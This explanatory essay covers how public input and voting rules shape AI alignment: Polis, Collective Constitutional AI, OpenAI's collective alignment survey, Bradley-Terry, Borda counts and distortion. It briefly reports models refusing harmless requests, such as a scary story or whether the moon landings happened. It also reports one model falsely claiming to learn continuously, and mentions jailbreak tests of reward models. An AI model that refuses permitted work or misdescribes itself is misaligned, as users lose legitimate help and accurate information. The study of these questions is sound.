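| Chloe | | agree | disagree |
| Dev | agree | agree | |
| Eve | agree | | disagree |

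Polis converts *agree* to 1, *disagree* to −1 and *pass* to 0, and provisionally fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal components analysis, a method that finds the directions along which people's votes differ most, to place each participant on a two-dimensional map. In this example, the statement about honesty doesn't affect the map because everyone who saw it agreed.

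A second method, k-means clustering, sorts the points into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In the table, Ana and Ben form one group and Chloe, Dev and Eve another. Dev and Eve have only one vote in common, on honesty, but each voted like Chloe on something divisive.

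This is a guess about Eve, who never saw the statement on free speech and might have rejected it. A larger table makes such guesses more reliable, but statements added late still get few votes. The clustering method also produces groups even when opinions vary smoothly, so two groups on the map don't prove that the public is split in two.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis in 2023 to write principles for a language model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, the result was the first language model that developers fine-tuned on principles from the public.

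The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. It didn't track race, so the researchers couldn't set a quota for it. They invited only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the last month and read news about it in the last four months. Pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam.

The filter excluded people who had no interest in AI or avoided it, and weighting could not have made up for their absence. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But discussing AI and reading about it is a stricter test than having heard of one product.

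The researchers told participants that their input would produce rules for training a chatbot. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant.

After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or garbled, and reworded others to keep them. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model could not report anything. As a result, the participants never settled whether an assistant should report a user's illegal activity, such as tax fraud. Assistants that can send emails can report it, so a developer who repeated the exercise would need to put the statement back.

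With 1,002 people and 275 statements, there were 275,550 possible votes, and people cast at most 14% of them. That is about 139 votes per statement on average. If those voters had been a random sample, an evenly split statement would have had a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 3 for a question that all 1,002 people answered.

The researchers had written 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They argue that the seeds made little difference among 275 statements. At least nine of the seeds reached the final constitution, a rate similar to that for all the statements, nearly half of which were included. But five of those seeds came from Anthropic's document, so the participants didn't independently produce everything that the two constitutions have in common.

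### From votes to a constitution

Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every group tends to agree, and worked down the list until they had 95 separate ideas. The participants had no say in this cutoff, which the researchers chose to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution so that the two documents would be comparable.

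The last statements to qualify had the equivalent of about 85% agreement in each group. Statements that failed included one that AI should be an ordained minister, which few people liked, and two seed statements that split the groups, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and turned each one into an instruction for comparing replies. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The Public constitution has 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appear in Anthropic's own constitution, which the researchers call the Standard constitution. The public version emphasizes objectivity, presenting all sides, and access for disabled people more than the Standard one does. It also tends more to describe what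 a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

Participants mostly agreed with each other. To measure this, the researchers calculated a polarisation index for each statement:

1 − |share who agreed − share who disagreed|

Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could get past partisan divides. The evidence for this is weak, because many of the statements gave people little to disagree about. For example, the Public constitution includes instructions to choose the response that is "most acceptable", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one with "the most good qualities". The median divisiveness score was 0.25, the score of a statement that 80% accept and 5% reject. An even split between *agree* and *disagree* scores 1. Agreement bias would also have made the consensus look stronger.

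### The public model and the baseline

The researchers trained one model on each constitution using Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training on written principles. In this method, the model writes two replies to a prompt, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices become the training data for a reward model. The researchers still used human ratings to train both models to be helpful. The models had the same starting data, settings and number of training steps, so only the constitutions differed.

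| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 | 22 |

The Elo scores come from people who talked to two models at once and picked the better reply, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The difference in helpfulness was not significant. The Standard model scored higher on harmlessness, by a margin that just reached significance. A 22-point difference means the Standard model would win about 53% of comparisons, so it is fair to call the two nearly equal.

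The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ benchmark tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a text gives too little information to answer a question about it. The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and race. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the model's principle about disabled people.

On political questions from American opinion surveys, the Public model's answers were slightly less like the public's than the other model's were. The match was 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think the Public model declined to give an opinion more often because its principles required it to be impartial. A neutral assistant won't answer as the people who asked for it would, so a developer can't check a public constitution by testing whether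 the model's answers match the public's opinions.

Some principles had effects that participants may not have expected. One principle favours the response that is "least scary", and the Public model refused a request for a very scary story about death. Another favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model claimed to learn and improve continuously, while the Standard model answered more accurately that training had fixed its knowledge. Participants who agreed that an AI should learn from its mistakes probably didn't want it to claim that it already did.

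Other examples favour the Public model. It explained that the moon landings were real and that dogfighting should be illegal, while the Standard model declined to answer. Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences, so these examples show that the models can differ in these ways, but not how often they do.

The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, some of them serious. For example, one public principle favours going along with questions "without filter", while others require the model to avoid anything harmful. A participant who accepted both kinds of principle had no way to say which should take priority.

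The experiment compared two documents, so it can't show that public participation caused the improvement in bias. Anthropic's staff could have written the sentence about disabled people themselves. The public decided to include it, but the tests did not measure whether that decision made the model more legitimate or more acceptable to users. According to Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution of its commercial model.

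*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the Public model's performance as a step towards more democratic alignment. It argues this partly on grounds of transparency, since people can read and debate a list of principles more easily than the choices of anonymous raters. It also raises the concern that, however well the public is sampled, the chosen principles govern the model even when it serves people who rejected them.

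### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI asked people to rank replies instead of principles. Its staff then compared the rankings with the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports results from just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

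The company chose the prompts, concentrating on subjects where people might reasonably want different behaviour. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reproduces one of them, a request for an explicit novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Each prompt came with four replies. Three represented different views of how to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. For 5 to 20 prompts each, participants ranked the four replies, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good reply. Those written judgements were also used to build CoVal, a dataset of crowdsourced criteria.

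The participants never read the Model Spec. To find out whether they agreed with it, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same four replies according to the document. The participants' rankings matched the ranker's about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

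The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of replies, two random rankings would agree half the time, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker was trained on human preference data before it was given the Model Spec, so it may have agreed with people because it could predict what they like. Running the same ranker without the Model Spec would help show how much the document contributed. If the ranker still agreed with people 75% of the time, the Model Spec would account for little of the match.

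OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and kept the wording that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed points the automated method missed, such as the value people placed on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method could handle far more responses, but its proposals depended on how one model interpreted the document.

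### What OpenAI changed and who decided

One adopted change clarified the rules on political persuasion. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign it concerns. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, includes both versions. The new wording also appears in the Model Spec that OpenAI published on 27 October 2025.

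Many participants favoured letting the assistant tailor political content to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it intended to allow this, but deferred the change until it had better safeguards.

OpenAI's internal reviewers made these decisions by weighing the participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably judge a user's intentions. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at OpenAI can propose a change and that a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

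The case for refusing tailored persuasion is strong. A participant saw one prompt and four replies, and a letter written to suit one voter may look merely helpful. The danger comes from millions of such letters, so nobody can see it in a single conversation. In an example from the October document, a 41-year-old father asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The approved reply gives general arguments without adapting them to him, because otherwise anyone could get a manipulative message by pretending to be its target.

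But this is also a criticism of the survey, because OpenAI set people's judgement aside for considering only single replies, which is all it had asked them to consider. It could have explained the risk and asked them again. If most had changed their minds, OpenAI would have had public support for its rule. If they hadn't, it would have known that it was overruling an informed majority.

OpenAI argues in its defence that public input mainly shapes defaults, which are how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything else. A user who dislikes a default can usually change it, so an imperfect survey does limited harm. But the company also reserves a small set of hard rules that users can't override, including the ban on tailored persuasion, and it warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to the most authoritative parts of the document. The defence therefore works well for an assistant's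 tone or level of detail, but it doesn't cover the ban, on which many participants disagreed with the company.

The company published its refusals and its reasons, which lets outsiders dispute them. It also lists legitimacy as a limitation of the study, because people may struggle to understand a process with so many automated steps.

### Later exercises

*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, addresses a different weakness in item selection. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied far more than the replies of 21 leading models. If all the replies a rater sees reflect similar values, the rater can't express a preference for different ones, however representative the sample of raters is. The team therefore had a model write sets of replies that differed in their values, and used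 them to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the United States, Brazil, India, Italy and France.

Since 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project has run a series of surveys called Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Participants answer set questions about AI, write short responses and vote on each other's. Repeating the survey can show how opinions change as people get used to the technology, which a single exercise like the one in 2023 can't do. Developers decide whether to act on the results.

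Anthropic took a more traditional approach to the much longer constitution, at 84 pages, that it published for Claude in January 2026. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the company consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including law lecturers, a California judge and a Vatican official. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the reviewers, noted that Anthropic has been open that the document is not a constitution that flows "from the governed". Expert reviewers can spot contradictions across the document that a panel voting on single sentences would miss, but they were not chosen to represent the public.

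### Who should have the final say

Some critics want more than better surveys. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials make the important decisions without political accountability, and that their financial and political incentives favour speed. She wants governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. OpenAI's survey partly meets the first two aims, but its participants had no power to hold the company accountable for its decisions.

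Other writers see public input as a way to win back trust. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that it would bring AI closer to what society expects, ease people's anxiety and increase adoption. The last two benefits give developers a reason to consult the public even if the developers change nothing afterwards, so a consultation should be judged by which proposals the developer adopted against its own earlier view. OpenAI's change to its rules on political persuasion hardly qualifies, since it only clarified an existing rule.

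Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions. Members would serve for two years, after three months of briefings. AI companies would have to train a model on one of the three constitutions to qualify for federal contracts that set this condition, but could ignore the council if they gave up those contracts. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) points out that regulating the contents of AI constitutions directly would conflict with the First Amendment. Using government purchasing instead may avoid that conflict.

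The council would have real power over the outcome but little over the agenda, because its members would choose among constitutions written by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. With only a hundred members, the council could also leave out small minorities. In a purely random draw, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have a 37% chance of having no member.

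*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries building their own national models should let citizens write and revise the constitution, and claims that this would bring a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI can't have. Public control also brings a risk of organised abuse. The paper addresses the worry that bad actors would take over by reporting a simulation in which the constitution stayed stable even when half of the participating citizens were malevolent.

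That result assumed well-meaning people held 75% of the committee's seats. A random draw from the same citizens would usually give them about half. For a committee of 20, the chance of drawing 15 or more well-meaning members would be 2%. Somebody would therefore have to screen the candidates, and whoever did would have much of the influence the proposal is meant to take from developers.

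## Combining many ratings into one result

Even if a developer asks the right people about the right items, the result can still depend on the rule used to combine their ratings. Rules differ in how much weight they give to strong opinions, whether they let a minority block a result, and whether they treat one person's *good* as equal to another's.

Suppose 100 people grade the two replies to the question about which political party is better. Sixty of them (group A) support the party that the one-sided reply argues for, and 40 (group B) support its rival.

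| Grade | One-sided reply | Balanced reply |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 50 | 5 |
| Good | 8 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 2 | 35 |
| Poor | 5 | 10 |
| Reject | 35 | 0 |

In group A, 54 people call the one-sided reply *good* or better and 33 say the same of the balanced one. In group B, the numbers are 4 and 22.

The simplest rule is to count approvals. If approval means a rating of *good* or better, the one-sided reply wins by 58 to 55. If *acceptable* counts too, the balanced reply wins by 90 to 60. When a chat product offers only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, each rater decides how good a reply must be to get a thumbs-up, so the developer can't tell which of these two counts it has.

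Averaging uses the whole scale. With 4 points for *excellent* down to 0 for *reject*, the one-sided reply gets (50 × 4 + 8 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1)/100 = 2.33 and the balanced reply gets 2.50, so the balanced reply wins. But the developer chooses the point values. If *excellent* were worth 4.5 points instead of 4, the one-sided reply would win by 2.58 to 2.53, and the ratings can't be used to tell which value is right.

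### Majority judgment

In their book *Majority Judgment* (2010), Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki describe a rule they designed for combining ratings without assigning points to them. People grade each item with words from a shared scale, and the item's result is its median grade, the middle one when its grades are ordered from best to worst. If the number of raters is even, there are two middle grades, and the rule takes the lower.

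For the one-sided reply, the 50th grade is *excellent* and the 51st is *good*, so its result is *good*. Both middle grades of the balanced reply are *good*, so the two replies tie. To break a tie, the developer removes one copy of the median grade from each reply and finds the medians again, repeating this until they differ. After one removal, each reply has 99 grades. The middle grade is now *excellent* for the one-sided reply and still *good* for the balanced reply, so the one-sided reply wins.

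The argument for the median is that it has majority support. At least half of the raters think the item deserves that grade or better, and at least half think it deserves that grade or worse. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how far the other grades are from it. Thirty-five people rejected the one-sided reply outright, but its median would have been the same if they had all called it *acceptable*.

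### Exaggeration

That insensitivity is also an advantage when raters exaggerate to get the result they want. Suppose nine members of group A find the balanced reply *acceptable* but mark it *reject*. Each takes two points off its total, which falls from 250 to 232. The one-sided reply now wins on the mean, by 2.33 to 2.32. The balanced reply's median doesn't change, because the nine grades were already below it.

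Changing one of *n* scores by *d* points moves the mean by *d*/*n*, so a rater who wants to shift the result gains by choosing the most extreme score. The median moves only when a grade crosses it, and making that grade more extreme has no further effect.

Raters can still manipulate a median if their honest grade isn't already on the side they want to move it toward. If five members of group A who think the balanced reply is *good* call it *poor*, only 50 grades of *good* or better remain and its median drops to *acceptable*. Majority judgment therefore reduces the reward for exaggerating without removing it. If the only choices are *good* and *bad*, raters can't pick a more extreme grade, but they can still mark an acceptable reply *bad* to help a favourite.

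### Consensus across groups

Group-aware consensus, the score that Polis uses to rank statements, is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, define it in two steps. The software first estimates, for each opinion group, the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and they keep a single early *agree* from counting as 100% support. A *pass* counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a *disagree* does.

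If *good* or better counts as agreement, the scores in the example are:

one-sided: 55/62 × 5/42 = 0.887 × 0.119 ≈ 0.11

balanced: 34/62 × 23/42 = 0.548 × 0.548 ≈ 0.30

The balanced reply wins easily, although fewer people approve of it. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says that one small group united in opposition can keep a statement's score low even when every other group supports the statement unanimously. This protects minorities and also gives them something close to a veto. Remesh, a similar platform, goes further and scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. The organiser usually defines the groups beforehand.

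The result therefore depends on how the raters are grouped. Suppose votes on other statements had divided the same 100 people differently, so that 35 of 60 in one group and 23 of 40 in the other approved of the one-sided reply, while approval of the balanced reply stayed at 33 and 22. The one-sided reply would then win, 0.33 to 0.30, even though no rater had changed a grade.

The score also depends on the number of groups. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly. A statement with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five, so a developer can't reuse a cut-off from one consultation in another. Huang and colleagues used a cut-off of about 0.72 with two groups. A statement could reach it with 85% support in both groups, or with unanimous support in one and 72% in the other. Their statements scored from 0.04 to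 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

### What the rules assume about words

Each rule relies on a different assumption about what people mean by their words.

| Rule | One-sided | Balanced | Winner | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of *good* or better | 58% | 55% | One-sided | Everyone draws the line for *good* in the same place, and strength of feeling doesn't matter |
| Mean score | 2.33 | 2.50 | Balanced | The steps between grades are equal, and equal for everyone |
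| Majority judgment | *Good*, ahead on the tie-break | *Good* | One-sided | Each word means about the same to everyone, but the steps can differ in size |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.11 | 0.30 | Balanced | As for the share of *good* or better, and the groups reflect the divisions that matter |

Taking the mean requires the most assumptions, because a reply's mean rating also depends on whether strict or lenient raters happened to see it. This matters less here, where everyone rates the same two replies, than in chat products and PRISM.

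A direct comparison avoids the problem, because it uses only the order in which each person places the replies. In the example, the one-sided reply would win a direct comparison by at least three people, no matter which grades in the two columns came from the same person. But a comparison doesn't record that many people who prefer the balanced reply reject the one-sided reply outright.

### From comparisons to scores

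Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so they need a method that turns many choices between two replies into one score per reply. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same idea in 1929 for tournament results. The model gives every reply *x* a score s(x) and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing *x* over *y* is

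P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula assumes that replies have one true order of quality and that raters who disagree with that order have made an error. This is reasonable when one reply contains an arithmetic mistake, but it poorly describes supporters of different political parties, who would disagree just as firmly if asked again.

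A third reply, in which the assistant refuses to discuss politics, helps show how the method handles real disagreement. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the one-sided reply, then the balanced one, then the refusal. The other 45 prefer the balanced reply, then the refusal, then the one-sided one. The one-sided reply beats each of the others by 55 to 45, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner.

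If raters see each pair equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks the balanced reply first with a score of 0.53, followed by the one-sided reply at 0 and the refusal at −0.99. The model predicts that 37% of people would choose the one-sided reply over the balanced one, but 55% actually do.

This happens because three scores can't reproduce all three results at once. The best fit matches only averages, so each reply's predicted average chance of winning equals the average share of comparisons it won. The one-sided reply won 55% of its comparisons. The balanced reply won 45% against the one-sided reply and 100% against the refusal, which averages 72.5%. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores rank replies by their average share of wins.

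### Borda counts and hidden context

Ranking options by their average share of wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that preference learning follows this rule when the data contain hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, their mood or the instructions they received.

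The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can give each reply any score independently of the rest. Under these conditions, one reply scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

The same paper also shows that this is harmless if people's values vary around each reply's average independently and in the same way for every reply, because the learned order then matches the order of average values. Ordinary carelessness can meet these conditions, but a political divide doesn't, because people who value one party's reply above its average tend to value the other party's below its average.

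In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a college admissions assistant asks its customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers are well off and would lose 1 point of value by reading about it, while the other 20% would gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so training steers the assistant away from mentioning it.

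More data wouldn't help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the order of average values. In the political example, suppose the 55 raters value the one-sided reply at 0.9 and the balanced one at 0.8, and the 45 value them at 0 and 0.9. The averages are 0.50 for the one-sided reply and 0.85 for the balanced one. If the 55 instead value them at 0.9 and 0.1, and the 45 at 0.4 and 0.5, the averages are 0.68 and 0.28. Every rater makes the same choices in both cases, so the data are identical, but the reply with the higher average differs.

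The Borda count is therefore not obviously wrong when it passes over a Condorcet winner. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the rule as favouring replies that many people find acceptable over replies with narrower but stronger support. That suits a public assistant answering a question about party politics. Critics answer that it also favours bland replies over distinctive ones, which is a drawback when someone has asked for a poem.

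Developers often collect several judgements on a pair of replies, keep only the majority's choice and discard how the votes were split. Halpern and colleagues point out that training on such labels amounts to using a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In the example, the one-sided reply wins both of its contests and comes first, so discarding the split reverses the result even though the people, their answers and the training method are the same.

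Raters can also sway a Borda count by answering strategically. If 36 of the 55 supporters of the one-sided reply falsely claim to prefer the refusal to the balanced reply, the balanced reply's average share of wins falls from 72.5% to 54.5%, and the one-sided reply wins with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason to expect some raters to misreport their preferences, but they don't measure how often raters do so. Someone who makes only a few of millions of choices has little reason to misreport them, though an organised campaign would have more.

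### Replies that shift the result

In the example, nobody ranks the refusal first, but including it changes the winner. Without it, the one-sided reply beats the balanced one by 55 to 45. Whoever chooses the replies to compare therefore influences the outcome, just as whoever writes a survey's statements does.

The list of candidate AI replies is partly accidental, because developers usually generate it by running a model several times, and the model may produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the list contains nine near-identical versions of the one-sided reply, one balanced reply and one refusal, and raters are indifferent among the nine. Each version wins half of its comparisons with the other eight and 55% of its comparisons with the remaining two replies, an average of 51%. The balanced reply now wins 45% of its comparisons with the nine versions and all of its comparisons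 with the refusal, an average of 50.5%. The one-sided reply comes first again, only because the list contains so many versions of it.

Halpern and colleagues describe a fix for near-duplicate replies by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, so that nine paraphrases count for about as much as one reply. They prove that adding a near-duplicate then barely changes the scores, provided that people's preferences change smoothly as the text changes. But somebody still has to define when two texts are close. Shared wording is an unreliable measure, because "Vote for the party with the better health policy" and "Vote for the party with the worse health policy" differ by one word but give opposite advice.

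*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats every method of learning from preferences as a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers thought of it as one. It also relays a caution from Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig about a more basic difference between elections and training: an election has a fixed list of candidates, while an assistant can produce an endless variety of replies, which change as training proceeds. Results about voting rules therefore apply most directly to a single prompt with a fixed set of replies.

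### When everyone agrees and the score doesn't

The theorem about Borda counts assumes that a reward model can score each reply independently of the others. A working reward model can't, because it also has to score replies that nobody has rated. It does so by learning weights for features that many replies share, and the resulting scores can contradict even unanimous judgements.

Suppose a crude reward model scores replies only by length, multiplied by one learned weight. Raters compare replies of 20, 100 and 110 words. They all prefer both longer replies to the 20-word one, which is too short to be useful, and they all prefer the 100-word reply to the 110-word one, which adds only padding. The best fit is a positive weight, because the longer reply wins the two comparisons with large differences in length (80 and 90 words) and loses only the one with a difference of 10. The model therefore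 scores the 110-word reply above the 100-word one, even though every rater preferred the 100-word reply.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this kind of failure isn't limited to Bradley-Terry training. As Halpern and colleagues state the result, it covers reward models that add up fixed features of a reply with learned weights. It applies to any loss (the penalty that training minimises) that can fall below its value for a tie and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing as the model's error grows. For every such loss, some combination of replies, features and raters makes the model reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the failure also occurs in richer kinds of reward model.

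Voting theorists regard respect for unanimity as a minimum standard, and every common voting rule meets it. The theorem shows that reward models can violate it, but not how often they do. Real reward models use thousands of features and usually adjust the features themselves during training, which should make such reversals rarer than in the example with length. A developer can look for reversals by checking the scores of pairs on which all raters agreed.

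### How much satisfaction comparisons can lose

Comparisons can't always identify the reply with the highest average value, so researchers have asked how bad the resulting choice can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this as "distortion" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. A method's distortion is the average value people would get from the best possible choice divided by the average value they get from the method's choice, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get half the value they could have had.

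In one model, each person gives each reply a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between replies according to their own Bradley-Terry model, where a number β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 5, a person who values one reply 0.2 more than another picks it 73% of the time, and a person who values it 1 more picks it 99% of the time. The second person cares five times as much, but their choice is only somewhat more predictable.

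For this reason some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that 20% of people value one reply at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that reply at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At β = 5, the first reply wins 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38% = 50% of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other replies also split evenly. The first reply has an average value of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, but the data look the same as if all the replies were equally good. With many replies to choose from, a developer who has one comparison from each person will almost certainly pick a worse one.

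Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each person makes one comparison and there are many replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. If people make several comparisons each, the same limit holds for any rule that gives a reply which loses every head-to-head contest no more than an equal share of the probability. The Borda count meets that condition. Its distortion never exceeds the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 at β = 5, and for large β its worst case is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum.

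Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum exactly. It skips the single score and trains the assistant so that, on average, people prefer its replies to those of any alternative version at least half the time. If a Condorcet winner exists, the assistant always gives that reply. Sometimes none exists, because majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when every individual is consistent. The assistant then varies its reply from one conversation to the next. This is sensible for jokes, but people who ask about political parties might reasonably object to getting a different answer each day.

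RLHF does worse when training must also keep the assistant close to its original behaviour, as is normal, and its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In the case that Gölz and colleagues construct, raters mostly compare two replies with a popular third one that the original model almost never produces. The reward model fits those frequent comparisons well but misjudges how the first two replies compare with each other, and the assistant can realistically give only those two. If the choice of replies to pair is correlated, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both situations.

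These results describe the worst case for one prompt at a time. The exponential result also requires that raters compare a very different mix of replies from the mix the model produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two mixes match. A method with a better worst case can still make a worse choice in some cases. With the 55 mild supporters and 45 firm opponents described above, Nash learning would select the one-sided reply, with an average value of 0.50, and the Borda count would select the balanced one, with 0.85.

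The same arithmetic applies to rankings of models. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous replies from two models, fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to their votes. By Gölz and colleagues' reasoning, the top-ranked chatbot could serve the average visitor considerably worse than a lower-ranked one.

One-word ratings of single replies can, under some assumptions, recover the average value people place on a reply, an advantage that comparisons lack. If the chance that someone presses thumbs-up rose in a straight line with how much they value the reply, the share of thumbs-up would track its average value exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares, a standard way of estimating averages, recovers average value whatever the hidden context, as long as the numbers report people's values. Both results depend on a given mark or number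 meaning the same thing from everyone, an assumption that comparisons don't need. A developer must therefore either assume that people's words are comparable or give up information about how strongly they feel.

Asking each person slightly more can soften that choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a public that is indifferent between two replies from one that is bitterly and evenly split. Two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the kinds of rater and their proportions, if preferences depend in a simple way on known features of the replies. The time people take to choose also gives some indication of how strongly they feel, and recording it takes no extra effort.

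### One score, a spread of scores or several answers

All the rules so far produce one result for everyone. A developer can instead keep the disagreement in the data, or have the model give different people different replies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues preserve information about disagreement by training a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. A reply that everyone finds mediocre and one that half love and half hate may have the same average, but the second has a much wider range. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the more harmless. They trained the model without information about which criterion each rater had used. The share of variation that the model could explain from the text was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. This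 drop showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. Scoring each reply by the low end of its predicted range cut this to 13.4% with one version of the method and 20.3% with the other. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to about 66%. The improvement came from using the low end, since the same models did worse than the ordinary one, at 30.5% and 32.1%, when replies were scored by their predicted average. The researchers did not train an assistant on these scores.

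Acting on the low end of the range gives great weight to the people who object most. That is easy to defend when they object to instructions for a weapon. On politics or religion, it would let a small group that hates a reply block it for everyone, much as Polis's rule does.

Giving different groups different replies can satisfy more people. If group A received the one-sided reply and group B the balanced one, 54 + 22 = 76 people would approve of the reply they got, compared with 58 for the best single reply. The groups are hard to find, however. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict individuals' ratings from different kinds of information about them. Age, sex and other demographic details added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. The person's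 own earlier ratings helped most. When a language model used those ratings to write a short description of the person's values, the description kept more than 70% of the useful information in the four larger datasets.

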